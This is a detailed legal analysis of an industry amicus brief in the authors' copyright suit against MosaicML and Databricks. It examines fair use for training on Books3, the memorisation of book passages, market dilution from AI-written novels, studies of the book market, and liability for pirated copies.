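The groups could have made a better distinction by comparing what readers receive. Warhol's portrait visibly contained Goldsmith's photograph, so Condé Nast's readers received part of her work. A new story from an MPT model would normally contain no passage by O'Nan, Makkai or the other plaintiffs. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) takes roughly this approach in the OpenAI case, arguing that courts should measure transformation by a model's output under realistic conditions.

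*Warhol* also requires judges to examine each use separately, which gives AI companies a reason to separate training from any infringing text a model later produces. Sag reported that the US Department of Justice made that distinction in September 2026, when it supported fair use in the OpenAI case. Examining each use separately could also hurt MosaicML, because Breyer could reach different conclusions about the general MPT models and StoryWriter.

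A use needs an independent justification only if its purpose is substantially the same as the original's. The Supreme Court said that a distinct purpose is itself a justification, because it serves the aims of copyright without replacing the original. If the authors prove a shared purpose, the standard becomes demanding, since the Court required a "particularly compelling justification" for a commercial use so close to the original's typical use.

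### Whether training is "non-expressive"

The groups repeatedly call the copying "non-expressive". CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article about the OpenAI case, similarly refers to a "purely computational purpose". On this view, a company that copies a book without using its expression has not taken what the author owns.

In a footnote, the groups add that the patterns in the books are facts. They compare AI training to *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the games company Accolade copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Copyright did not protect the console's technical requirements, and Accolade could not discover them without copying. The Copyright Alliance answers that the *Sega* court gave the programs less protection than "more traditional literary works".

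A more basic difficulty is that statistics about a text can range from simple facts to the text itself. Nobody could reconstruct a novel from the number of times "lamp" appears in it, but the next-token probabilities that a language model learns are much more detailed.

If a novel contains the sentence "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk," and its first six words appear nowhere else in the training data, "dusk" follows them 100% of the time. A complete table of such statistics for every position in the novel would amount to a copy of it.

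Real models can't store that table. They have to fit trillions of tokens into a limited number of weights, so they mostly keep patterns that recur across many books. But they can retain particular passages too. The probability that a model will reproduce a passage after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(last token, given all the others)

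If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%. The same training process can therefore produce a general sense of how sentences work or a memorised paragraph, and a judge needs test results to know which one it produced.

The companies say the MPT models do not reproduce the plaintiffs' books. The publishers object that the companies' expert, Evans, used a method described in the expert's own declaration as "not a realistic simulation". This may not be a weakness, because researchers often test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a real passage, which makes copying more likely than in ordinary use. If Evans did this and still found little copying, the result helps MosaicML.

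The publishers also cite two 2026 studies in which researchers recovered large portions of books from language models. Those results show that memorisation can happen, but they concern newer commercial models.

Even a model that memorised nothing may have benefited from expression. The publishers quote the companies' motion as saying that training captures the "structure of language", and they answer, much as Chhabria did in the Meta case, that an author's choice and order of words is expression. That is true of a particular sentence in a book, but much less true of a habit that a model picks up from thousands of books, such as ending a chapter on an unanswered question, because no single author owns such a habit.

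Charlesworth (2025) argues in a law review article that fair use in the earlier technology cases depended on the copier not trying to capitalise on authors' creative expression, whereas developers of generative AI are trying to do that. This seems right about why developers value books. Telephone listings are also full of statistical patterns, but nobody would expect a model trained on them to tell a good story.

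Sag, a law professor who has studied copying by search engines and similar technologies since 2009, offers a version of the "non-expressive" argument that withstands this objection. In the OpenAI brief, Sag rejects "vague assertions" that models "absorb" expressive value as a reason to find that training is not transformative. Sag's test is whether the public receives the author's original expression. A judge can apply that test, and it explains why search engines won their cases. The authors could fairly respond that it replaces the statute's question about purpose with one about whether the output infringes.

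### StoryWriter as the hard case

The groups' argument is hardest to defend for StoryWriter, which MosaicML built and advertised for fiction. The publishers say StoryWriter's purpose is "plainly the same" as that of the novels. The groups write that none of the applications they list shares the books' purpose, but the list does not include writing stories.

The companies could still make a reasonable defence. StoryWriter had a technical purpose, which was to show how much text a model could take in. It was also designed to read stories as well as write them, so an editor might use it to check a manuscript for contradictions. If its stories contained nothing from the plaintiffs' books, Sag's approach would favour fair use on the first factor even though the output was fiction.

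Sequels would be harder to defend. Copyright owners control derivative works, including sequels and adaptations, and the publishers argue that MosaicML designed StoryWriter to produce them. They cite a 1989 case about an unauthorised outline for a *Rocky* film. MosaicML's epilogue to *The Great Gatsby* was lawful because that novel is out of copyright. A user could also generate an epilogue to a plaintiff's novel, and the publishers add that poor writing would not make it less derivative. Evidence that people had done this would bring StoryWriter much closer to the facts of *Warhol*, though it would not show that the model's main purpose was to write unauthorised sequels.

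If StoryWriter does share the novels' purpose, MosaicML will struggle to show that it needed these particular books. It needed long texts to teach the model to handle them, but it might have managed without any book still in copyright. The out-of-copyright books in PG-19 made up about a tenth of RedPajama-Books, or 2.6 billion tokens, and StoryWriter's extra training on fiction probably used only half that much text. Some of PG-19 is non-fiction, and all of it is more than a century old, so a model trained on it would probably have written stories that sounded dated. That is a commercial reason to prefer modern novels, but not an especially compelling one.

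*Warhol* treats transformation as a matter of degree, as does Chhabria's footnote about models designed to compete with the originals, so Breyer doesn't have to find StoryWriter either wholly transformative or a mere substitute. On that view, StoryWriter would have a weaker claim to transformative use than MPT-7B, and evidence of market harm would count for more.

### Open models, long documents and hospitals

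The groups end the argument with three points about MosaicML's work. The first, about the free release of the MPT models, is that open models and documented training data let university laboratories and non-profit institutes check results, study bias and build on one another's research. That description is accurate for the three models in the authors' original case. But the argument is in tension with A.I. Progress's opposition to laws requiring developers to disclose their training data, and with Databricks' decision not to publish a list of sources for DBRX.

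Later research by other people also doesn't automatically give MosaicML a research purpose. On this point, the Copyright Alliance in the Meta case quoted *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the photocopying case, in which the court said that a newspaper could not fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism just because its business was news reporting. MosaicML has a better argument than Texaco did because it used the copies to make something new, but that argument has to rest on what MosaicML itself made.

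Second, the groups point to the use of long-document models to review legal and medical records. They do not mention that the MosaicML model best suited to very long inputs was StoryWriter. MPT-30B could handle about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, while StoryWriter was trained on excerpts eight times as long. StoryWriter gives the companies their most direct link between copying novels and a use unrelated to literature. A model that learns to follow a character through 200 pages may also get better at following a patient through a long medical history. But the groups cite no lawyer or doctor who used StoryWriter, and MosaicML did not advertise it for that work.

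The third point concerns hospitals, businesses and public agencies that use platforms "like Defendants'" to train models on their own data. This shifts the argument from the MPT models to MosaicML's paid service. A hospital that trained a new model entirely on its own records would not need Books3. One that adapted MPT-7B would benefit somewhat from the books, since they supplied 3% of that model's training tokens, but the groups do not name a hospital that did this.

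## The brief's third argument: competition from AI-written books is not market harm

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in the Meta ruling that a company can make a highly transformative use of books and still lose if the use hurts their sales too much. CCIA, NetChoice and A.I. Progress therefore spend the last five pages of their brief on the market, mostly on the theory of market dilution. They argue that AI-written novels are ordinary competition, however many there are, as long as they copy nothing protected from existing novels.

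### How dilution is supposed to work

Chhabria reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Copyright protects authors' sales so that people will keep writing.
2. The fourth factor counts harm from substitution, which happens when people get something else in place of the original.
3. A reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of one by a human author has made a substitution, even if the new book copies no passage from the old one.
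4. A single competing book usually does too little damage to matter, so courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of harm.
5. A language model can produce millions of competing books with very little time or creativity, so the small losses could add up.

Chhabria expected some authors to suffer much more than others. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. He thought Agatha Christie's sales were safe, but that a flood of AI-written mysteries could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also thought gardening guides and news articles were more vulnerable than most novels, because readers care less about who wrote them. He predicted that authors would often win the fourth factor, and therefore the case, because of dilution.

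The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view in its May 2025 report on AI training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes the main passages. The Office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory" but thought the statute's wording supported considering it. It warned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training, and would make it harder for readers to find an author's work. It also thought a model could harm the market by imitating an author's style.

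The three groups also use the phrase "uncharted territory" to argue for caution, but they do not cite the Office. They describe Chhabria as the only court to propose the theory. That is a fair description of the courts, but it leaves out the Copyright Office, which had endorsed the theory a month before he did. The Office's report does not bind Breyer.

### Alsup's schoolchildren

The writers suing Anthropic had also predicted an explosion of competing works. Alsup replied that their complaint was no different from one about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and the groups quote this passage in full.

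The comparison shows that competition alone cannot be the problem. Nobody thinks a novelist could sue a school because its pupils grew up to write rival novels, even if they had learned from the novelist's own books. But the comparison ignores scale, which was Chhabria's main objection to it. A pupil who becomes a novelist might publish a book every year or two. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as "Coral Hart" who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in one year under 21 pen names. They sold about 50,000 copies in all, or roughly 250 each. No other romance writer would notice one such book, but a few hundred people working at that rate could fill a genre.

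The groups are wrong to write that Chhabria's discussion of dilution does not seriously contend with Alsup's reasoning or with other precedent. Chhabria quoted Alsup's schoolchildren passage, explained why he rejected it, and then discussed most of the decisions the groups rely on, though they may think he got those decisions wrong.

Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, objects to dilution in the OpenAI case. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that the organisation calls it "ordinary competition". Authors Alliance also warns that a rule adopted for AI would spread beyond AI. For example, a linguist might copy 10,000 novels to find out how plots work and publish a guide that helps thousands of people write their own. The copying looks like fair use today, but under a broad version of dilution the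 guide's success could count against fair use. Chhabria's version partly addresses this concern, since he thought the harm would rarely be large enough to matter outside generative AI.

Other defenders of training treat dilution claims as attempts to own a genre. Copyright professors supporting Anthropic made this argument in April 2026, according to MLex's *Professors say copyright law can’t be ‘stretched’ to include genres via ‘dilution’* (2026). OpenAI (2026) argues in its own case that the law does not recognise dilution as harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels and has no right to keep other people's Regency romances off the market.

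That is correct, but dilution would not give her such a right. Anyone could still write and sell a Regency romance, with or without a language model. The dispute is over whether a developer may copy *Bridgerton* without permission to build a language model that helps people write such novels. The groups blur this distinction when they say the theory "condemns" new books. They argue that a work infringes only if it takes protected expression, and cite cases such as *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), in which Woodland, a model, accused the rapper Lil Nas X of copying his Instagram photographs. Those cases are about whether a new work infringes. In the Mosaic case, the companies admit copying the books, and the AI-written novels matter only as a possible consequence of that copying.

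### Losses that copyright ignores

Section 107 refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", and the groups argue that a loss counts only if the defendant's use substitutes for that particular work. They rely on two Supreme Court decisions that excluded other kinds of loss.

In *Campbell*, the 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Court said that a "lethal parody" may destroy demand for a song, as a scathing review may for a play, without causing harm that copyright recognises. Ridicule makes people stop wanting the original, whereas a pirated copy substitutes for it.

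An AI-written novel falls between the two. Imagine that the lighthouse romance from earlier in this reference loses 1,000 sales to each of three rivals:

- a parody that makes the keeper and the smuggler look ridiculous;
- a pirated edition;
- a new AI-written romance about a different keeper and smuggler.

*Campbell* excludes the first loss, which comes from criticism, and counts the second, which comes from substitution. On the third, Chhabria emphasised that the reader bought the new book instead of the old one, as with piracy. The groups emphasise that the new book contains nothing of the author's, which is arguably a stronger position than the parodist's, since a parody has to borrow. *Campbell* does not resolve this, because the Court was separating criticism from substitution and had no reason to consider mass-produced novels that neither criticise a book nor substitute for it in the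 usual way.

The groups also overstate the result by saying the Court held that the parody was fair use despite the risk to demand. The Court left open whether the parody harmed the market for other rap versions, so a new recording with plenty of original material could still cause harm that counts against fair use. This gives the Mosaic authors only limited help, because copyright owners control adaptations of a song but not other songs in the same style.

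In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court told judges to consider the source of a loss as well as its size, and to weigh the loss against the public benefits of the copying. The groups quote the opinion as rejecting claims based on lost revenue "even if directly translated into foregone dollars", but the Court used those words to describe the losses from a lethal parody, not lost revenue in general. The groups join them to the phrase "all or nothing", which comes from a passage twelve pages earlier about how fair use applies to computer code.

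In context, the advice about the source of a loss could help either side. The Court thought that much of Java's value to Google came from programmers' effort to learn it, and that Oracle had no claim to that value. The source of the loss is the novelists' own work if AI-written novels sell because the models learned from novelists' prose, but not if the models would have written just as well without those books.

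The public benefits also help the groups less than they suggest. In the Meta case, Chhabria gave little weight to benefits such as help with taxes, because *Google v. Oracle* is mainly about the creation of new expression. By that standard, fraud detection adds little to the companies' case on the fourth factor. New novels do count, so the same AI-written books can count as both a benefit to readers and a harm to authors.

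### The video game cases

The groups' best precedents are two Ninth Circuit decisions that bind Breyer. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade's copying let it sell its own games for Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix repeatedly copied the software inside Sony's PlayStation while developing a program for playing PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code, but it could replace the console. The court accepted that Sony might lose money but still found fair use, because copyright gave Sony no monopoly over machines that play its games.

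The groups twice quote *Sega* to argue that "a use which simply enables the copier to enter the market" for similar works causes no harm that counts. The quotation is accurate, but the court's conclusion was narrower. The court had just explained that taking over a work's market may be enough by itself to defeat fair use. It then wrote that "the same consequences do not and could not attach" when the copier merely becomes a competitor, meaning that such competition does not automatically defeat fair use.

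The *Sega* court also considered how much damage Accolade was likely to cause, which it would not have needed to do if such competition never counted. It observed that video game players usually buy more than one game, and described Sega's likely loss as minor. Novel readers also buy more than one book, which helps the companies. But a judge who follows *Sega*'s method would still have to ask how large the loss was, and Accolade had released a handful of games rather than thousands.

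Chhabria said both cases were different because the competing products gained nothing from the creative parts of what the defendants had copied. Accolade needed the console's technical requirements, and the good design of Sega's games did not make Accolade's more fun. A language model, by contrast, writes better fiction because it has trained on good fiction. The groups respond that training is non-expressive, a disputed claim that, if true, would make both cases comparable to this one.

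*Sega* contains a better argument for them. The court said that a game succeeds because of what the player experiences, and it saw no sign that Accolade had copied any of that. Similarly, a reader of a story generated by an MPT model would normally encounter none of the plaintiffs' sentences, characters or scenes. *Sega* therefore favours MosaicML if Breyer focuses on what reaches the public, though he has reason to follow Chhabria if he focuses on what made the product good.

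### Whether the copying causes the harm

The groups' most original objection is about causation. An AI-written novel competes with every similar novel, including those no developer copied. They argue that if millions of other authors suffer the same loss as the plaintiffs, copying the plaintiffs' books cannot be the cause.

Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose that a model trained on all 196,640 books in Books3 enables people to sell 10,000 competing novels a year. Without any of those books it would be a worse writer, and people would sell only 6,000. One novelist has ten books in the dataset, and each competing novel costs her 20 cents a year in lost income. For simplicity, suppose also that every book contributes equally to the difference of 4,000 novels. Her ten books then account for this many:

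4,000 × (10 ÷ 196,640) ≈ 0.2 novels a year

| Books used in training | Competing novels a year | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of Books3 | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| All except her ten | 9,999.8 | $1,999.96 |
| None | 6,000 | $1,200 |

Of the $2,000 she loses each year, $800 is due to developers copying everyone's books, including 4 cents from copying her own. She would lose the other $1,200 even if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. Chhabria would not count that $1,200, because he thought the proper comparison was with that scenario, not with a world without models. A novelist whose books were never in the dataset also loses $2,000, including $800 because developers copied other people's work.

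The groups are therefore right that leaving out one author would make almost no difference. The effect would probably be even smaller than 4 cents, since a model already trained on nearly 200,000 books learns little from ten more. But they are wrong to infer that the copying is harmless, because the copying as a whole causes the $800 in harm.

*Campbell* gives the authors a reason to count that larger sum. The Supreme Court said judges should consider both the harm from the defendant's own actions and what would happen if conduct "of the sort engaged in by the defendant" became unrestricted and widespread. Without this test, almost any copier could say that one more copy made no difference. MosaicML copied nearly 200,000 books at once, rather than ten by one novelist, and a ruling that this was fair use would allow every developer to do the same.

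The groups could reply that the test normally adds up many people's uses of one work, not one company's use of many works. Even if 100 developers copied the novelist's ten books and nobody else's, her loss in this example would be about $4 a year. To reach $800, Breyer would have to add up the harm across books as well as developers, which neither *Campbell* nor the cases the groups cite require. Adding up the harm across books still seems more realistic, because no developer would train a model on one novelist's books alone.

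The brief's point about authors whose books weren't copied is weaker. Cheap pirated copies of a bestselling thriller may also take sales from other thrillers. The writers of those other books can't sue, because nobody copied their work, but that doesn't make the piracy harmless. The comparison is imperfect, since the pirated author would normally lose more than the others.

The mismatch is more serious because Books3 dates from 2020, so everyone in it had published before ChatGPT appeared. Chhabria thought dilution would hurt writers who were not yet established the most, and many of them had no books for MosaicML to copy. The people most likely to suffer may therefore have no claim, while established authors sue over a harm that mostly falls on others. Sag makes a related argument in the OpenAI case, calling individual rights a poor fit for a collective harm, but allows that what the brief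 calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

The ablation studies that the companies discuss in their answer to the complaint may provide evidence to replace the invented figures. Such studies could show how much worse a model writes when trained without books, though they would not measure lost sales. The difference might be small for MPT-7B, which got only 3% of its training tokens from books, and larger for StoryWriter.

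### Free speech

The groups also argue that dilution threatens the First Amendment. They rely on *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that lengthened copyright by 20 years. The Court reasoned that copyright already protects free speech by leaving ideas free for anyone to use and by allowing fair use. It saw no need for further constitutional review unless Congress altered copyright's "traditional contours".

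The groups argue that a judge who treated new, non-infringing books as a harm would alter them. They cite a February 2026 article by Edward Lee, *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*, as general support, but they do not quote it or explain its reasoning.

The argument has some force because fair use is one of the two protections *Eldred* relied on, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Golan v. Holder* (2012) that these two protections are the contours it meant. It would be strange to shrink fair use because people might otherwise publish too much. But *Eldred* was about an Act of Congress, which the Court upheld. A judge who applies the fourth factor to a new technology is still applying fair use, even if developers lose. A ruling for the authors also wouldn't stop anyone from publishing an AI-written novel. It could make models more expensive and so reduce the number of new books,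 but any copyright licence can have that effect.

The groups add that authors could use dilution claims to suppress opposing views, since a model trained on a book can help someone write a reply to it. Existing law mostly addresses this concern. If the reply persuades readers that the first book is wrong, *Campbell* already excludes the lost sales from market harm. If readers choose the reply because it is cheaper, the harm does not come from its point of view. The groups tell Breyer that he need not examine the First Amendment in detail, and he will probably take that advice.

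### What the authors can prove about these models

The groups say the authors appear to have no evidence of a competing book written with the defendants' models and rely instead on "generic press clippings". This objection may help MosaicML most, but the groups devote only a sentence to it.

Chhabria set out four questions that the authors suing Meta had failed to answer. They are at least as difficult for the Mosaic authors.

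| Chhabria's question | In the Mosaic case |
|---|---|
| Can this model write competing books, or will it soon? | MosaicML built StoryWriter for fiction, but its published sample was weak, and a model from 2023 will not improve by itself |
| Which AI-written books compete with the plaintiffs' books? | The five plaintiffs write literary fiction, horror and books for young readers, which may have quite different markets |
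| How many sales do the plaintiffs lose, and will the losses grow? | Studies of the whole market are available, but they do not isolate these authors' sales |
| How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the books? | Ablation studies might provide part of the answer |

MosaicML has the burden of proving fair use, so the lack of evidence hurts it as well as the authors. But Meta had the same burden and won, because the authors suing it had no figures to counter its expert's evidence. Chhabria also refused to presume harm, because *Campbell* does not allow judges to do so when a use goes beyond mere duplication. He contrasted the case with *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which an appeals court could infer lost sales because a website lent out complete copies of the publishers' books for free.

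*Campbell*'s test of widespread conduct reduces the authors' burden but may not remove it. Chhabria quoted the test but still wanted evidence about Llama in particular, "and not just any LLM". If Breyer agrees, the authors will need to show what the MPT models or DBRX can do. He could instead read the test to cover better models that other companies trained in the same way, which would make research on the book market much more important.

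### Research on the book market

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues tried to measure dilution directly. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres such as romance, fantasy and crime that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures. The researchers ran AI-detection software on the full text of every book and compared sales up to 90 days after release.

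| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much as the average book with none. But these books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. They also made up 31% of new entries on the researchers' lists of the 25 top-ranked books in each genre. The 15 highest earners each took in more than $220,000 before Amazon's commission.

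The researchers' main finding is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. That implies a 54% fall in revenue per selling book, but the sample's design could explain much of it. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it started almost empty. Even if the same number of books had come out every quarter, it would have been 13 times as large by early 2026. Older books also tend to sell less, which would lower the average even if nobody used AI.

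A second comparison avoids this problem by using only each book's launch period. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genre groups, and in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text. This is better evidence that human authors are earning less per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that human-written books' share of the top 25 fell most in the genres with the most AI-written books. That is consistent with dilution, although those genres would have more AI-written books in their top 25 even if readers chose at random. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is observational, so other changes in self-publishing might explain some of the decline.

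The study's findings apply poorly to the Mosaic plaintiffs, who are established authors, not new self-publishers. Human-written books earned more in only one genre group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%, and one of the five plaintiffs, Brian Keene, writes horror. The study also does not identify which models people used or estimate how well those models would have written without copyrighted books, so it does not answer Chhabria's first and fourth questions.

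The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were already active before language models arrived, a group that includes everyone in Books3. This finding helps MosaicML more, but displacement is a high bar, since an author can lose income and still keep writing. The supply of books has clearly grown. A chart in NBER's summary of their work, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), shows that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to between 140,000 and 150,000 a month through 2023, then grew faster.

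An earlier experiment tested whether readers would accept AI-written prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading university writing programmes, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. The 28 writers and 516 other readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human versions, while the general readers slightly preferred the AI versions for quality. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, both groups preferred the AI versions. On writing quality, the estimated chance of choosing AI was 58% for the trained writers and 70% for the general readers. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw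 text cost a median of $81.

The experiment suggests that even distinctive literary authors may not be as safe from imitation as Chhabria assumed. But 450 words is much shorter than a novel, and the readers might have chosen differently if they had known which passages came from a machine. The researchers also thought that general-purpose models had a stronger claim to fair use than models fine-tuned on one writer. StoryWriter falls between these, since MosaicML fine-tuned it on fiction by many writers. The researchers quote the Copyright Office's observation that fine-tuning usually narrows a model's abilities and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original works.

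The later study, on Amazon sales, became the subject of a court dispute. Its lead researcher, Tuhin Chakrabarty, was also an expert for the authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Another of their experts, Michael Lasinski, had submitted a supplemental report. The two companies asked Judge Sidney Stein to strike that report and stop the authors from relying on the study, contending that the authors' lawyers had paid for the study. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). But on 2 October the authors said they would no longer rely on the study, and four days later Stein granted the companies' unopposed request.

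Lawyers from the same firm represent the Mosaic authors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that they filed a notice about the study with Breyer on the same day as a similar filing in the OpenAI case. If the Mosaic authors have also given up the study, they have lost their most direct evidence of dilution. Stein's one-paragraph order did not decide who paid for the research, whether its figures were right, or whether authors could use other evidence of market harm.

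## What the brief does not address: pirated copies and lost licence fees

CCIA and its partners ask Breyer to hold that training a generative AI model on copyrighted works is fair use. The authors' motion is mostly about an earlier step, MosaicML's admitted download of Books3 and RedPajama-Books, and the groups never discuss where those books came from. Breyer could accept all three of their arguments and still rule against the companies on the download, much as Alsup approved Anthropic's training but not its pirated library.

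In a footnote, the groups say that copying whole books was necessary to reach the statistical patterns inside them, as with the code in *Sega* and *Connectix*. That explains why MosaicML needed complete books, but not why it took them from a pirate collection. Accolade, the defendant in *Sega*, had bought the game cartridges it copied. Judge Alsup pointed this out when Anthropic relied on the same two cases, and he refused to treat the first copy of a book as just another intermediate copy.

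The groups also do not discuss licence fees, although both 2025 rulings would have helped them on that issue. They come closest when they quote *Google v. Oracle* on lost revenue.

The groups may have deliberately left piracy out of the brief. Two members of A.I. Progress, Anthropic and Meta, have had to defend downloading material from pirate sites, and the groups would gain little by reminding the judge of that.

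### The other amici

PayAuthors counts nine requests to file amicus briefs, in docket entries 420 to 448, but does not name the filers or identify which side each supports. Three of the nine are for the briefs already discussed, all filed on 27 August.

| Docket entry | Amici | Side | Source of the books | Licence fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 431 | Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, STM | Authors | Support the authors in a footnote | Say that unpaid training harms a real market |
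| 443 | EFF, Chamber of Progress | Companies | Say that the source should not decide fair use | Call the argument circular and impractical |
| 448 | CCIA, A.I. Progress, NetChoice | Companies | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Members of STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers, publish more than 60% of English-language journal articles. The Association of American Publishers represents about 120 publishers and News/Media Alliance more than 2,000. In their footnote, the three associations back the authors' motion on unauthorised acquisition and on distribution, then turn to training. Of the amici in the table, only EFF and Chamber of Progress argue about the download at any length.

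### One use or two

Suppose a critic downloads a pirated copy of the lighthouse novel and writes a scathing review. The review is fair use, but the download is harder to classify. If it is a step in writing the review, it shares the review's purpose and probably passes the first fair use factor. If it is a separate use, its purpose was to get a novel without paying, which is ordinary infringement.

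The statute does not specify where one use ends and the next begins. Alsup relied on *Warhol* when he distinguished Anthropic's copies from one another.

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave two reasons for objecting to pirated copies in his order on Anthropic. The narrower one, which decided the issue, was that building a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use and was not transformative. Training on some of the books later did not excuse it.

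Alsup's broader reason would apply to almost any company that downloads pirated books. He doubted that any defendant could show it was reasonably necessary to take a book from a pirate site when it could have bought the book or otherwise obtained it lawfully. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the copy for a transformative purpose and then deleted it. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule.

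Alsup distinguished Anthropic's situation from two others. In one, nobody could buy the work, as when critics of a cult quoted from a training manual that its members had promised to keep secret. In the other, the copier picked up pirated material incidentally, as Google did when it indexed websites that had posted stolen photographs.

The broader rule would be very bad for MosaicML. Novels by writers such as O'Nan and Makkai are ordinary commercial books, and Books3 was a collection of books, not of web pages that happened to include some. Second-hand copies of its 196,640 books, at an assumed $5 each, would have cost about $980,000, not counting the cost of scanning. That is nearly five times what MosaicML spent on training MPT-7B, though a company with $64 million in venture funding could have paid it.

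The narrower ruling fits MosaicML less well because the company trained its models on all of RedPajama-Books, whereas Anthropic held many books it never trained on. But MosaicML also downloaded Books3 separately and used only a filtered fiction subset for StoryWriter. The authors could argue that the rest of that download, and any copies the companies kept after training, resemble a smaller version of Anthropic's library. Breyer would need to know how long the copies stayed in cloud storage and what Databricks later did with them.

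Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the purpose of the training. He thought that ruling out fair use because a download is piracy "begs the question", since a court uses fair use analysis to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

He was right that the label alone proves nothing, since the critic's download is unlawful only if it isn't fair use. But this does not answer Alsup's point about necessity, because Meta and MosaicML could have got the text they needed from paid copies. The companies' best response is that the third factor concerns how much of a work the copier needed, not whether the copier could have bought it.

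Chhabria did not decide the claim over Meta's torrenting, because neither side had asked for summary judgment on it, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. A transformative purpose in training is a weaker justification for distributing books to others than for copying them.

### What the download could cost

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle before the trial over its pirated library. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, as Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reported. The payment is larger than the roughly $1.3 billion that Databricks agreed to pay for MosaicML.

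Anthropic's settlement shows that a company can pay heavily for where it got its books, even after a court has ruled for it on training. But a settlement creates no precedent, and Anthropic may have paid partly to avoid the uncertainty of a jury trial.

Statutory damages make the amounts grow quickly. A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if it was innocent. If Breyer certified a class whose members owned 50,000 eligible books, an invented figure, damages of $750 per book would total $37.5 million.

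| Award per book | Total for 50,000 books |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $10 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $37.5 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $7.5 billion |

If the court does not certify a class, the five authors could recover only for their own books, and the sums would be trivial to Databricks. If it does, whether MosaicML infringed wilfully could matter more than anything a model wrote. Alsup gave bad faith no role in deciding fair use, but noted that it counts in deciding wilfulness. In their paper on The Pile, Gao and colleagues had openly acknowledged the lack of consent, so MosaicML may find it hard to show that any infringement was innocent.

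### EFF and Chamber of Progress on the source of the books

EFF and Chamber of Progress make three objections to what they call a data provenance requirement, a rule that a developer can't claim fair use unless it obtained every copy lawfully.

EFF and Chamber of Progress argue first that the authors are relying on dicta. Alsup's broader rule was dicta, but his refusal to excuse the library was a holding, and the authors can use it if they show that MosaicML kept books in a similar way. EFF and Chamber of Progress also describe it as "settled law" that a transformative purpose covers a download from an unauthorised source. They quote Chhabria's decision for this, which is no more binding on Breyer than Alsup's.

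They next object that such a rule would bring good faith back into fair use. They quote the Supreme Court's remark in *Google v. Oracle* that copyright is not "a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". They also borrow a leading copyright treatise's example of a reporter who lies to get access to a politician's private papers and finds something the public ought to know. Losing the story because of the lie would be a bad result.

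The objection does not fit Alsup's reasoning. Anthropic accepted for the purposes of its motion that it had acted in bad faith, but Alsup based his ruling on what it did with the copies rather than on its motives. The reporter also had no lawful way to buy the politician's papers, so Alsup's doubts about pirating books that are on sale would not apply. The law in California's federal courts is also less clear than EFF and Chamber of Progress imply. Alsup observed that the Ninth Circuit had treated good faith as relevant and had not reconsidered the point since *Warhol*.

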